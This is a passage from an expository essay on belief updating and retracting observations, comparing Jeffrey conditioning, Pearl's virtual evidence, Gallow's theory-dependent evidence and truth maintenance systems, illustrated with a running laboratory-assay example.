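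One reader of the essay proposed that the agent condition only on the proposition that its inference algorithm had received a message about an observation. Its likelihoods would then account for everything that could have gone wrong before the message arrived. Demski replied that the agent would have to model all of those possible errors explicitly. Bayesian guarantees of good learning usually require the truth to be among the agent's hypotheses, so they apply only if the world is small enough to fit inside the agent's model.

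The reader thought that modelling "an extra channel effect or two" was only a difference of degree, but accepted the point about the hypotheses. The essay illustrates that point with a fair coin and an agent that considers only two hypotheses, that the chance of heads is one-third or two-thirds. Each toss doubles the odds in favour of one or the other. The numbers of heads and tails are equal infinitely often, and each time the next toss moves one hypothesis from 1/2 to 2/3, so the agent never settles. The reader asked whether this would still happen if the true chance were 0.500001. The agent would then eventually settle on the nearer hypothesis, but Demski was more worried about an adversary who deliberately keeps the evidence balanced. Logical induction, the alternative Demski favours, also has a hard boundary, because a logical inductor trusts its list of theorems.

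AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent, is an extreme case of the dogmatist's position. It receives a sequence of inputs, chooses actions, and bases its predictions on the whole history. Its hypotheses are all the computer programs that could be producing the inputs, with more weight on shorter programs. AIXI is certain of the inputs but not of what caused them. If it receives the input "the assay was positive", some of its programs describe a positive assay and others describe a careless assistant who misreported the result. If the assistant later admits the mistake, weight shifts from the first group to the second. No one has to foresee the error, as long as some program can generate it.

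But AIXI requires infinite computing power, so a real agent can only approximate it with a much smaller set of hypotheses, and missing error models become a problem again. Even the ideal version doesn't account for an altered log, because its hypotheses are all about where the inputs come from, and none includes the possibility that the history it reads differs from the inputs it received.

### Certainty without content

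In *Imaginary Foundations*, Schwarz (2018) takes a position between the two speakers. He agrees with Jeffrey that the senses don't make anyone certain of facts about the world, but he thinks Jeffrey's account leaves a gap. It lets a glimpse of a cloth raise your credence in "green" to 0.6 without explaining why 0.6 is the right figure. If you look again from the same spot, the second look should hardly change your credence, because it is just like the first, whereas a look from a new angle should change it. If you have kept only your credences about the cloth, you may have no record to tell these cases apart.

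Schwarz's solution starts with a robot that becomes certain of a special proposition each time its sensors send a signal. The proposition can be a bare tag such as "A" or "B". He calls these propositions "imaginary", by analogy with imaginary numbers. The robot has prior credences about how likely each tag is in each state of the world, and it conditions on the tag in the ordinary way. The tag has no other role. It does not describe the cloth or the electrical activity in the sensor, which the robot may know nothing about.

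In his example, the robot starts with credence 1/3 in each of red, green and blue. The tag it receives has probability 1/4 if the cloth is green and 1/8 if it is red or blue. Conditioning raises green to 1/2 and lowers the other two to 1/4 each. If the robot treated a second, identical look as independent evidence, green would rise to 2/3. But it remembers the first tag and expects the same one again from the same position, so the second look barely changes its credences. An agent that receives two copies of one laboratory record needs to reason the same way.

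Because a tag is not a claim about the world, no later discovery can show it to be false, and the robot can stay certain of it forever without harm. The robot's credences about the cloth all stay below 1 and can rise or fall. In *Isaacs and Russell on updating without evidence*, Schwarz applies the idea to someone who always recognises a friend but sometimes mistakes a stranger for her. If it really is the friend in two thirds of the cases where it looks like her, the right credence that it is her is 2/3, even when it is.

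The robot still needs an error model when it uses tags, because every link between the tags and the world comes from its prior. Schwarz admits that a sufficiently strange prior could make the sight of red litmus paper strong evidence that the paper is blue. He also accepts that exact conditioning on raw signals often requires too much computation. He considers a shortcut in which a sensory module passes its single best guess about the surroundings to the main system, which interprets that guess as an input.

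Human vision may do something like this. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, and they still look unequal after you measure them. If you are certain only of how the lines look, you can trust the ruler, whereas if you had to accept what you see as a fact, you would have to conclude that the ruler was wrong.

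## Accepting an observation with less than certainty

An agent that has no model of how assistants go wrong can still avoid certainty by moving its credence in a positive assay (E) to some figure below 1 when a report arrives. Richard Jeffrey, whose views one speaker in Demski's dialogue defends, proposed a rule for updating the agent's other credences after such a change. In an example of his that Yablo quotes, someone looks at a cloth by candlelight. Their credence that it is green goes from 0.3 to 0.7, that it is blue from 0.3 to 0.25, and that it is violet from 0.4 to 0.05.

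### Moving the assay up and down

Jeffrey conditioning makes one assumption, called rigidity. The report may change the agent's opinion about whether E is true, but not its opinion about what would follow if E were true, or if E were false. P denotes the agent's credences before the report, and P′ denotes its credences afterwards.

1. Probability theory requires that P′(H) = P′(H given E) × P′(E) + P′(H given not-E) × P′(not-E).
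2. Under rigidity, P′(H given E) = P(H given E), and P′(H given not-E) = P(H given not-E).
3. So P′(H) = P(H given E) × P′(E) + P(H given not-E) × P′(not-E).

In the assay example, the probability of contamination (H) is 0.5 if the assay is positive (E) and about 0.012 if it is negative. On Monday the assistant phones in a result over a bad line, and the agent becomes 80% confident that the assistant said "positive" and that the assay was positive. On Tuesday a colleague remembers a negative plate, and the agent lowers the probability of E to 0.05. On Wednesday both admit that they never looked, so the agent returns the probability of E to its original value of 0.18.

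| Day | Credence in E | Credence in H |
|---|---|---|
| Before any report | 0.18 | 0.1 |
| Monday | 0.8 | 0.40 |
| Tuesday | 0.05 | 0.037 |
| Wednesday | 0.18 | 0.1 |

The last row restores the original credence in H exactly. Monday's shift multiplied the probabilities of both possibilities with a positive assay by 0.8/0.18 and those of both possibilities with a negative assay by 0.2/0.82. Within each pair, the ratio of contaminated to clean stayed the same, so later shifts could undo the change.

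If Monday's shift had raised the probability of E to 1, the second factor would have been zero, and the two possibilities with a negative assay would have gone from 0.01 and 0.81 to 0. The agent would have lost the ratio between them, and P(H given not-E) would have become zero divided by zero. Ordinary conditioning is the special case of Jeffrey's rule in which the probability of E reaches 1, and it is the only case the agent cannot reverse.

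### New probabilities and likelihood ratios

The computer scientist Judea Pearl proposed a different way to supply uncertain evidence, called virtual evidence. The agent receives a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the signal is if E is true than if E is false, instead of a new credence in E. It multiplies its odds on E by that ratio, then updates everything else as before. *Uncertain Evidence in Probabilistic Models and Stochastic Simulators* (2022) describes the two methods as running in opposite directions, since Jeffrey's input concerns the probability of the fact given the signal and Pearl's concerns the probability of the signal given the fact.

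Either form converts into the other if the agent's earlier credence is known. The ratio is the new odds divided by the old odds. Monday's shift raised the odds on E from 18:82 to 4:1, a ratio of about 18.2. Multiplying the old odds by the ratio gives the new odds, which can be converted back into a probability.

It is easy to confuse a likelihood ratio with a new credence. Suppose an image classifier inspects the plate and outputs "80% positive". If half the plates in its training data were positive, the odds have gone from even to 4 to 1, so the output amounts to a likelihood ratio of 4. In this laboratory, where only 18% of assays are positive, that ratio raises the credence in E to 0.47 and the credence in H to 0.24. An agent that took the 80% as its new credence in E would get 0.40 for H. Experiments in *Uncertain Evidence in Probabilistic Models and Stochastic Simulators* confirm that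 such misreadings can change the results drastically.

*The Mathematics of Changing one's Mind* (2018) suggests that Jeffrey's rule is for correcting an agent's beliefs and Pearl's is for improving them by adding new information. By that standard, an expert who has already weighed everything the agent knows can supply a new credence for Jeffrey's rule, while a classifier that has seen only the plate should supply a likelihood ratio for Pearl's.

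### Whether the order should matter

With Jeffrey's rule, the order of two updates can affect the result. Suppose the agent also looks at the batch, finds it slightly cloudy, and sets its credence in contamination to 0.6. The table shows this update combined with the one from Monday's phone call. The last row uses ratios instead of set credences. The ratio for the cloudy look is 13.5, which would raise the credence in H from 0.1 to 0.6 without other evidence.

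| Updates | Credence in E | Credence in H |
|---|---|---|
| Set E to 0.8, then H to 0.6 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| Set H to 0.6, then E to 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Multiply the odds on E by 18.2 and on H by 13.5, in either order | 0.96 | 0.90 |

Many critics have counted this order dependence against the rule. In an example from Weisberg's *Commutativity or Holism?*, a detective's final opinion of the maid should not depend on whether the murder weapon turned up in her room before or after she gave her alibi. The encyclopedia entry *Conditionalization* attributes order dependence to a deeper gap in the rule, which places no limit on what can count as evidence.

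Weisberg accepts a reply by the philosopher Marc Lange, that reversing the numbers does not reverse the experiences. Suppose one glance at a jellybean raises your credence that it is red from 0.1 to 0.8, and a second raises it to 0.9. If you reverse the numbers, you go from 0.1 to 0.9 and then down to 0.8, so the second glance now counts against red, although neither glance did before. The same is true of the cloudy batch. Raising H from 0.1 to 0.6 takes a ratio of 13.5, but after Monday's call H is already at 0.40, so a ratio of 2.2 is enough. The first two rows of the table therefore describe different evidence. *Quantum Belief Characterization* (2026) gives a similar explanation, that soft evidence has meaning only relative to the agent's current beliefs.

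This defends the rule, but it also means that an agent cannot store "set H to 0.6" as a description of what it saw. Hartry Field suggested in 1978 that each experience should multiply the odds by a fixed ratio, which makes the order of experiences irrelevant. Daniel Garber soon objected with an example in which a glimpse of a tablecloth in a dim room raises your credence in "green" from 0.2 to 0.4, multiplying the odds by 8/3. If every identical glimpse has the same ratio, ten of them will raise your credence to 0.9998, though you learned almost nothing from the last nine.

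### Red lamps and a red jellybean

Weisberg's own objection to Jeffrey's rule is more serious for an agent that needs to retract evidence. Suppose you see what looks like a red jellybean, and your credence that it is red rises from 0.1 to 0.9. Then you notice that the lamps are tinted red. Your credence should go back to 0.1, because the jellybean's appearance no longer gives you any reason to think it is red. But if you used Jeffrey's rule to raise your credence that the jellybean is red, learning about the lamps cannot lower that credence.

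Let R be "the jellybean is red" and L be "the lighting is red". Before you look, R and L are independent, because the lighting doesn't affect which jellybean is on the table.

1. Independence works in both directions, so P(L given R) and P(L given not-R) both equal P(L).
2. The look changes your credence in R. By rigidity, the two conditional probabilities keep their old values, so P′(L given R) and P′(L given not-R) still equal P(L).
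3. P′(L) is a weighted average of those two equal numbers, so it equals P(L) as well. L and R are therefore still independent, and P′(R given L) = P′(R) = 0.9.

L is an undercutting defeater, which means it removes the support for R without being evidence that R is false. According to the proof, L can lower your credence in R after the look only if it already counted against R before the look.

The assay has the same structure. Before Monday, whether the assistant reads the plates had no bearing on what this plate showed. If the agent then moves E to 0.8 by Jeffrey's rule and learns that the assistant never looked, its credence in E stays at 0.8. The agent could still return E to 0.18, as it did on Wednesday, but that change was a new input from outside and did not follow from its credences.

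If the order of updates is not supposed to matter, you cannot notice the lamps first and then discount the look. This follows from a theorem by Carl Wagner, which Weisberg cites. Under mild conditions, two Jeffrey updates give the same result in either order only if each multiplies the odds by the same ratio whether it comes first or second. Raising a probability from 0.1 to 0.9 multiplies its odds by 81, so the look would have to multiply your odds by 81 even when you already knew about the lamps. Weisberg concludes that users of the rule must either let order matter or give up holism, the view that what an experience supports always depends on background beliefs.

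### A finer set of possibilities

Wagner (2011), in *Is conditioning really incompatible with holism?*, replies that Weisberg applied the rule where rigidity plainly fails. *The input problem for Jeffrey conditioning* explains why. Before the agent looks, red lighting is no evidence about the jellybean's colour, but afterwards it should count heavily against red. Looking changes a conditional probability, so the agent should spread its credence over combinations of colour and lighting instead of updating on R and not-R alone.

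An example from Gallow's *How to Learn from Theory-Dependent Evidence* shows how this could work. Sabeen thinks a cube is equally likely to be red or green, and there is a 10% chance, by her estimate, of trick lighting, which can make either colour look like the other. The cube looks red.

| Possibility | Before the look | After the look |
|---|---|---|
| Normal light, red cube | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| Normal light, green cube | 0.45 | 0 |
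| Trick light, red cube | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Trick light, green cube | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Her credence in a red cube rises from 0.5 to 0.95. If she then discovers the trick light, only the last two rows remain, and her credence returns to 0.5.

A Jeffrey shift over the four rows produces exactly this result, so the rule is compatible with undercutting, but someone has to supply the last column. Weisberg points out that any change of credence counts as a Jeffrey update if the possibilities are divided finely enough, so the rule no longer constrains the update. *The input problem for Jeffrey conditioning* accepts that this weakens the case for the rule. Part of the rule's appeal was that nobody has to describe an experience in enough detail to condition on it, but now the possibilities must cover the lighting, the health of your eyes and whether you are dreaming.

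Other defenders argue that the missing step lies outside the rule. Miller argues that conditioning is only one part of learning from perception, and that the other part need not preserve independence. In *For True Conditionalizers Weisberg's Paradox is a False Alarm*, Huber (2014) notes that Weisberg has extended the argument to ranking theory and Dempster–Shafer theory, two alternatives to ordinary probability, and denies that it succeeds against any of them.

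### Evidence that depends on a theory

Gallow shows how to calculate the last column. On his account, Sabeen's experience gives her different evidence depending on which background theory is true. If the light is normal, her evidence is that the cube is red. If it is a trick light, she has no evidence about the colour. She conditions on the appropriate evidence within each theory, then averages the results, weighting each by her old credence in that theory: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95.

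Conditioning on the sentence "if the light is normal, the cube is red" would instead delete only the second row of the table and rescale the others, raising her credence in trick lighting from 0.1 to 0.18. But the cube's looking red gives her no reason to suspect trick lighting, because she thought a trick light no more likely than a normal one to make it look red.

The rule suits the laboratory where the assistant skips the reading 4% of the time and records a coin toss instead. A "positive" record is evidence that the assay was positive only if the assistant read the plate. The agent's credence in E becomes 0.96 + 0.04 × 0.18, or 0.967. If the agent learns that nobody read the plate, it properly retracts the observation, and its credence returns to 0.18 in E and 0.1 in H.

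However, the correct figure is 0.915, which came from conditioning on the same record with a full error model. A coin toss comes up "positive" half the time and an honest reading only 18% of the time, so a "positive" record makes it more likely that the assistant skipped the reading. Gallow's basic rule does not account for this effect because it leaves the credence in each background theory fixed. An extended version lets theories gain or lose credence according to how well they predicted the evidence they share, here the word "positive". It raises the credence in a skipped reading from 0.04 to 0.104 and gives 0.915 for E.

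By then the agent has used as much information as the error model needed. Gallow concedes that Sabeen could have reached 0.95 just by conditioning on "the cube looks red". But he objects that she might come to doubt that belief too, for instance if she learns that someone has given her a drug that makes her a poor judge of how things look to her. Adding another layer of appearances wouldn't help, because she could come to doubt that layer as well. Such doubts seem far-fetched for people, but a program whose stored inputs someone may have altered is in much the same position.

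Gallow's rule also gives results that depend on the order of the experiences if the agent applies it to each one in turn and keeps only the resulting credences. His remedy is for the agent to keep the starting prior and the full list of theory-dependent evidence, and recalculate from those.

### Updating on how something was learned

Yablo drops rigidity for a different reason. Al and Betty each toss a fair coin, and you learn that at least one landed heads. If you read this on a sign, the probability that both landed heads is 1/3, as in ordinary conditioning. If you instead see one coin land heads, cannot tell whose it is, and do not see the other, the probability is 1/2, because the unseen coin still has an even chance of heads. You learn the same proposition in both cases, but the probabilities conditional on it differ.

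In his alternative, active conditioning, the agent lists what the learning event might have shown it, weights each possibility by how likely it now seems, and averages its old credences conditional on each. In the second case, you saw either Al's heads or Betty's, with equal probability. The probability of "both heads" is 1/2 conditional on either, so the average is 1/2.

A standard Bayesian would condition on everything about how the news arrived. Yablo replies that a complete description would be bafflingly complex, and that nobody has prior credences ready for it. But he admits that no algorithm can determine how seriously to take each thing an observation might have shown. His rule can change conditional probabilities, which an answer to Weisberg must do. It doesn't by itself make evidence revisable, though, because "at least one landed heads" still gets probability 1 in the coin example.

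In *An Objective Justification of Bayesianism II*, Leitgeb and Pettigrew (2010) start from the principle that an agent should make its credences as accurate as possible. They show that Jeffrey's rule violates this principle unless rigidity is assumed, and they derive another rule for cases without it. In *Radical probabilism and Bayesian conditioning*, Bradley (2005) thinks rigidity can fail whenever a change in belief gives grounds for changing a conditional belief. He therefore treats conditioning as a tool for judgment rather than a valid rule of inference.

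### Where the 0.8 comes from

None of this answers Schwarz's complaint that Jeffrey's rule doesn't explain why an input, such as the 0.8 after the phone call, is right. Jeffrey thought such numbers come from involuntary processes that are neither rational nor irrational. Weisberg disagrees, arguing that someone who becomes more confident in Marxism after smelling strawberries is surely making a mistake.

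A full answer would be a function that takes the agent's current credences and its new experience and returns the right inputs. *The input problem for Jeffrey conditioning* argues that no such function exists for an agent with beliefs only about the outside world. The obstacle is again the repeated look, because a credence of 0.4 in "green" doesn't show whether an earlier glimpse produced it, so it can't determine how much a new glimpse should count. A software agent can avoid this difficulty by logging its inputs, but it then relies on the log as well as its credences.

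A wrong input can do lasting harm. Trpin (2019), in *Jeffrey Conditionalization*, describes a microbiologist, Freya, whose sample contains one of two bacterial strains, A or B. A certain trait appears in 75% of the parts of strain A and in every part of strain B. The sample is in fact strain B, and Freya starts with a credence of 0.5 in each strain. She inspects 40 different parts with a poor instrument, and each time she becomes 70% confident that the trait is present. Although she correctly judges each time that the trait is more likely present than absent, Jeffrey's rule raises her credence in strain A to 0.99. Starting with a credence of 0.99 in strain B barely helps, because it falls to 0.53 after two inspections.

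Before her first inspection, Freya expects the trait with probability 0.875, the average of 0.75 and 1. The inspection lowers her confidence in the trait to 0.7, so it counts against the strain that always has it. Over many updates, the rule shifts her credences toward the hypothesis whose predicted frequency is closest to her own confidence. In another version, with five possible strains, her confidence alternates between 0.9 and 0.6. She becomes nearly certain of the strain that has the trait 75% of the time, because 0.75 is her average confidence.

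This behaviour is useful when the numbers are frequencies. *Getting Wiser from Multiple Data* (2024) notes that Jeffrey's rule is central to expectation maximisation, a standard method for fitting statistical models to data. *Pearl's and Jeffrey's Update as Modes of Learning in Probabilistic Programming* (2023) associates Jeffrey's rule with making estimates for a whole population, which needs many tests, and Pearl's rule with diagnosing an individual from a few tests.

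Freya's problem goes away if her 70% is the instrument's accuracy. Suppose it signals "present" with probability 0.7 when the trait is there and 0.3 when it is not. A "present" signal then has probability 0.6 under strain A and 0.7 under strain B. Forty such signals multiply the odds on strain B by about 476 and raise her credence in B, the true strain, to 0.998.

Trpin considers the objection that Freya's inspections were misleading. He replies that she was always more confident that the trait was present than that it was absent, and that a good rule should not turn such evidence into near-certainty of a falsehood. He suggests using Jeffrey's rule only when the agent judges the evidence significant, or replacing the rule, though he notes that a replacement could expose her to bets she is sure to lose. But if 0.7 were an accurate credence given everything she knew, the trait would be missing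 from about three parts in ten, and she would be right to favour strain A. The better lesson is that an agent should not adopt an instrument's confidence as its own credence.

### Withdrawing one report among several

Jeffrey's rule appeals to designers mainly because it doesn't need a complete model of how reports go wrong, only inputs that stay below 1. But how the agent stores those inputs matters. Suppose that after Monday's phone call, a different laboratory runs a second assay with the same error rates and independent errors. The result is positive, and the agent conditions on it. Then the first assistant withdraws Monday's report.

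| What the agent does | Credence in E | Credence in H |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the phone call and the second assay | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Sets E back to 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| Divides the odds on E by 18.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Without the phone call, the second assay would have taken both credences to 0.5. Setting E back to its old value fails because the second assay was also evidence about the first assay's result, and the reset discards part of that evidence. Dividing by the ratio removes only what the phone call contributed.

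To do this, the agent must know that the phone call contributed a factor of 18.2, which it cannot work out from a credence of 0.95. It also needs to know whether any other report came from the same source, because two copies of one record do not have separate ratios to divide out. If E and not-E are the only possibilities it considers, it cannot infer from "the assistant never looked" that there is anything to withdraw.

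## Keeping a record of the reasons for each belief

An agent can find out what a withdrawn report contributed to its beliefs only if it has recorded what it concluded from what. Philosophers and computer scientists have studied such records for decades, mostly in systems without probabilities, where an agent either believes a statement or doesn't and stores its reasons with each belief.

### Reasons that further information can defeat

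A conclusion is defeasible if new information can require a reasoner to give it up while keeping all the premises. Pollock's *Defeasible Reasoning* gives the example of someone who has seen many white swans and concludes that all swans are white. A black swan in Australia refutes the conclusion, but the earlier swans were still white. By contrast, anyone who rejects the conclusion of a valid deduction must also reject a premise.

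The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart introduced the term "defeasible" in the late 1940s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning*, Roderick Chisholm applied the idea to the senses, arguing that appearances give us good but defeasible reasons for beliefs about the physical world.

Pollock distinguishes two kinds of defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the conclusion false. If you believe that all swans are white and Herbert, an ornithologist, tells you that some are not, his testimony rebuts your generalisation. An undercutting defeater only removes the conclusion's support. If Simon, whom you trust, then tells you that Herbert is incompetent, that undercuts Herbert's testimony. You still believe that Herbert said it, and he may be right by accident, but you no longer have a reason to agree with him.

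Retracting an observation is usually a case of undercutting. If the laboratory assistant admits that nobody read the plate, the agent loses only its reason to infer the assay result from the report. If the assistant says instead that the plate was negative, the agent has a rebutting defeater, which is evidence that the reported result is false.

Pollock and Gillies, in *Belief Revision and Epistemology*, describe how an agent learns from testimony. Perception gives the agent a reason to believe that someone made a report. Because the agent has found such reports to be generally true, it then has a defeasible reason to believe the report.

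An agent that records its reasons can handle the red lighting example that Weisberg used against Jeffrey's rule. The agent has stored its inference from "looks red" to "is red", and learning that the lamps are red defeats that inference. But the agent still has to know that red lamps make other things look red, as it would for an error model.

### Doyle's truth maintenance system

In 1979 the computer scientist Jon Doyle described a program that keeps these records automatically, called a truth maintenance system. *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision* (Doyle, 1992) describes how the system works alongside a second program, the reasoner, which draws inferences and passes each one to the system with its reasons. The system then works out which beliefs currently have support, treating each belief as a unit with no internal structure.

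A reason, or justification, has three parts: the beliefs that must be present, the beliefs that must be absent, and the belief it supports. A premise has a reason that requires nothing. The program labels a belief "in" if at least one of its reasons is satisfied, and "out" otherwise. "Out" means only that the agent has no adequate reason to hold the belief, not that it thinks the belief is false.

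The table shows a network of six beliefs about one batch of medicine, as the agent first labels them and after each of two possible corrections.

| Belief | Reasons on record | At first | The report was about another batch | Nobody read the plate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant reported a positive assay | Premise | in | out | in |
| The assistant never read the plate | None at first | out | out | in |
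| The assay was positive | The assistant reported it, and "never read the plate" is out | in | out | out |
| The assay belongs in this month's count of positives | The assay was positive | in | out | out |
| The batch's seal is broken | Premise | in | in | in |
| The batch should be held back | Either the assay was positive, or the seal is broken | in | in | in |

If the agent discovers that the report was about another batch, the reasoner withdraws the premise that the assistant reported a positive assay for this batch, and Doyle's program updates the labels.

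1. "The assistant reported a positive assay" has lost its only reason, so it goes out.
2. "The assay was positive" depended on that report and has no other reason, so it goes out too.
3. The entry in the monthly count depended on the positive assay, so it also goes out.
4. "The batch should be held back" has lost one of its two reasons. The seal is still broken, so the belief stays in.

If the assistant instead admits that nobody read the plate, the reasoner adds a reason for "the assistant never read the plate", and that belief is now labelled in. The report stays in because the assistant did send it. But "the assay was positive" requires "the assistant never read the plate" to be out, so it loses its support, and the labels of the beliefs that depend on it change as before.

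A program that deleted everything it had derived from the report would ship a batch with a broken seal. Doyle's rule is to keep a belief until its last independent justification fails. The broken seal would not count as independent if an inspector had marked it as broken only because the assay was positive. If the agent had recorded this, it would drop the belief that the seal was broken when it dropped the assay result. Researchers have begun testing whether language models can revise beliefs this way.

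The agent can also reverse a retraction. If the admission turns out to be a forgery, the reasoner withdraws the reason for "never read the plate", and the beliefs that the assay was positive and that it belongs in the monthly count come back in. The reasoner doesn't have to repeat the inferences, because the program kept the reasons while the beliefs were out.

This flexibility depends on what the designer enters as a premise. When two beliefs contradict each other, a companion procedure called dependency-directed backtracking traces the reasons for both and defeats one of the assumptions behind them. In Doyle's system, an assumption is a belief held only because some other belief is out. The procedure never removes a premise. If the designer had entered "the assay was positive" as a premise, and ten correct records then contradicted it, the program would reject what the records showed and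 keep the false observation, much as the conditioning agent did when it blamed the good records. The reasoner could still withdraw the premise, but the record-keeping system would not prompt it to.

### Beliefs that support each other

Suppose the agent records a positive assay as a reason to believe that the batch is contaminated, and contamination as a reason to believe that the assay was positive. If the agent then withdraws the assistant's report, the two beliefs still support each other. A program that checked one reason at a time would keep both indefinitely, although nothing else supports either.

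Doyle therefore requires a non-circular chain of reasons from premises to the belief. To check this, a program can mark every affected belief as out and then restore only those it can reach from the beliefs that remain. The check may involve much of the network, even when the agent has withdrawn only one report.

Reasons that depend on a belief being out can also leave the program with no valid labelling, or with more than one. If a belief's only reason is that the belief itself is out, no labelling works, because labelling it out gives it a valid reason to be in, and that reason fails once it is in. If each of two beliefs has the other's absence as its only reason, two labellings work and the program has to choose one. Doyle designed the program to change as few labels as possible, but finding the smallest change took too long, so it uses an approximation.

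### Storing the assumptions behind each belief

Doyle's system holds only one set of beliefs at a time. To find out what it would believe without the assistant's report, it has to relabel the network, then relabel it again to restore the original beliefs. *An Assumption-based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) describes a system that avoids this by storing, with each belief, every minimal set of assumptions from which the belief follows.

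In the laboratory example, let *read* be the assumption that the assistant read the plate, and *seal* the assumption that the seal inspection was accurate. The agent records one set of supporting assumptions for "the assay was positive", {*read*}, and two for "the batch should be held back", {*read*} and {*seal*}. The agent keeps a belief as long as it still accepts every assumption in at least one of the belief's sets. When it learns that nobody read the plate, it stops accepting *read*, so it drops "the assay was positive" but keeps "the batch should be held back" because of {*seal*}.

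The test is fast because a computer can store each set as a string of ones and zeros, with one position per assumption, and compare two sets in a few operations. The agent doesn't have to relabel anything. It can also work out what follows with and without *read*, and compare the results.

The agent does most of the computation earlier, when it adds a new inference. In one of de Kleer's examples, a program has recorded that x + y = 1 under the assumptions {A, B} or {B, C, D}, that x = 1 under {A, C} or {D, E}, and that A, B and E cannot all be true. It now infers that y = 0 and has to find the assumptions this depends on.

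1. It combines each set for x + y = 1 with each set for x = 1. This gives {A, B, C}, {A, B, D, E}, {A, B, C, D} and {B, C, D, E}.
2. It drops {A, B, D, E}, which contains the contradictory combination of A, B and E.
3. It drops {A, B, C, D}, because {A, B, C} is already enough.

The program stores the remaining two sets with "y = 0". Circular support does no harm in this system. When the program passes a set of assumptions around a loop of reasons, the set comes back either unchanged or larger, so the program has nothing new to store.

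However, the number of sets can grow exponentially. Suppose a conclusion requires ten facts, and the agent has two independent reports of each. Choosing one report for each fact gives 2^10, or 1,024, minimal sets of assumptions. With twenty facts there are more than a million sets, while Doyle's system would need only 41 reasons, two for each fact and one for the conclusion.

De Kleer considered the method practical even with 1,000 assumptions, partly because small contradictions usually rule out most combinations. He thought it was hard to construct a problem that would force the system to check every combination. But a system can become too slow well before that point, and an agent that double-checks its facts will naturally produce cases like the one above. Provan (1988) proved that, for almost all logical expressions, finding the minimal sets takes time exponential in the number of assumptions.

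The designer also has to decide in advance what the agent may need to retract. De Kleer advises attaching a separate assumption to any justification that might later fail. His program can delete a justification that has no such assumption, but he calls this a bad idea because the program may already have discarded other results over a contradiction derived from that justification. He instead retracts a justification by declaring its assumption contradictory, but undoing this also takes a lot of computation. An agent that might learn that a retraction was forged would do better to keep the assumption in its records and stop accepting it.

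### Defeating a defeater

In 1995 the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung showed that a program can work out which arguments to accept without examining their content. It needs only a list of the arguments and which ones attack which. The most cautious of Dung's methods accepts every argument that nothing attacks and rejects every argument that an accepted one attacks. It then repeats these two steps, ignoring attacks from rejected arguments, until nothing changes.

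For example, the agent might have three arguments about the assay:

- *Report*: the assistant reported a positive result, so the assay was positive.
- *Admission*: an email from the assistant admits that nobody read the plate, so the report is no evidence about the assay.
- *Hijack*: someone else had control of the assistant's email account that day, so the email is no evidence of an admission.

*Admission* attacks *Report*, and *Hijack* attacks *Admission*. Before the agent learns about the hijacking, nothing attacks *Admission*, so the agent accepts it and rejects *Report*. Afterwards, the agent accepts *Hijack*, because nothing attacks it, and rejects *Admission*. *Report* then has no remaining attacker, so the agent accepts it again, which is called reinstatement. In Pollock's swan example, Simon's remark about Herbert likewise defeats Herbert's testimony and so reinstates the conclusion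 that all swans are white.

The procedure can also end without a verdict. In an example from Pollock and Gillies, Brown tells you that Smith is unreliable, and Smith tells you that Brown is unreliable. Each argument attacks the other, so Dung's cautious method has no unattacked argument to start from and leaves both undecided. Less cautious versions allow two acceptable positions, one in which you believe Brown and one in which you believe Smith. Pollock's theory accepts only arguments that hold in every such position, so it also leads you to withhold judgment.

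All these verdicts depend on the arguments the agent has constructed so far. Pollock points out that a reasoner can find a defeater by thinking longer, without any new information. An agent might have the email account's login records for days before noticing that they undermine the admission.

### In or out, with nothing between

These labels do not show how strong the evidence is. "The assay was positive" gets the same label whether the assistant misreads one plate in a thousand or one in five. If two equally simple reports conflict, the agent cannot use the labels to prefer the more reliable source.

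Pollock and Gillies add strengths to the arguments. An argument is only as strong as its weakest step, and a conclusion is as strong as the strongest undefeated argument for it. This is easy to compute, and it prevents ten copies of a record from counting for more than one. But it also prevents ten independent records from doing so, whereas a Bayesian agent grows more confident with each. The rule comes from Pollock's 1995 theory of strengths, which he later rejected and replaced with another in 2002.

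Pollock nevertheless thought that probabilities were the wrong measure of justification. He describes a pollster who interviews 100 people and is 99% sure that she recorded each answer correctly. If her errors are independent, the probability that all 100 entries are correct is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 0.37. Pollock considers it absurd to conclude from this that she could not justifiably report that 79 people preferred one product. But 0.37 is the right probability for every entry being correct, and she can be much more confident that the true total is close to 79. A system with only two labels would mark all 100 entries as "in", mark the exact total as "in", and use it in further inferences as if it were certain.

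The two approaches can work together. de Kleer and Williams (1987) added probabilities to the assumption-based system to find faulty components in machines. Suppose that in the laboratory *read* and *seal* are independent, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8. The probability that at least one of the two reasons for holding the batch back is sound is then 1 − 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.98. If the assistant withdraws the report, the probability falls to 0.8. The stored sets show which probabilities to combine, so the agent can remove one report's contribution without changing the others.

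### Whether to keep reasons at all

All these systems require the agent to record its reasons when it forms a belief. If an agent reads the assistant's report, writes "contaminated batch" in a summary and stores no link between the two, retracting the report later will not change the summary. Doyle's program cannot find a connection that the reasoner never gave it.

Some philosophers have argued that a rational agent shouldn't keep such records. Doyle's system follows what they call a foundations theory, in which an agent should hold a belief only if it has a satisfactory reason for it. They prefer a coherence theory, in which an agent may keep a belief as long as it fits with the agent's other beliefs, wherever it came from.

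Gilbert Harman argued in *Change in View* (1986) that people rarely remember why they believe what they do, and that storing all their reasons would clutter their minds. If they had to abandon every belief whose justification they had forgotten, they would lose most of what they know. Harman proposed that people should instead give up a belief only when they positively believe that their reasons for it were bad.

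This advice is sensible for people, but it doesn't remove the need for records. If you have forgotten that a belief came from the assistant, learning that the assistant made up results won't show you that your reasons for the belief were bad. Harman's point about clutter applies less to software, because a program can store its sources far more easily than a person can memorise them.

The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors also thought the issue important for computers. *The dynamics of belief systems* (Gärdenfors, 2011), an essay first published in 1990 and reissued as a chapter, compares the two theories. By Doyle's summary, Gärdenfors objected that storing reasons takes too much computation, doesn't match human psychology, and may be unnecessary. Gärdenfors proposed that an agent could rank its beliefs by how reluctant it should be to give them up, a ranking known as epistemic entrenchment.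 One can sometimes reconstruct the agent's reasons from that ranking.

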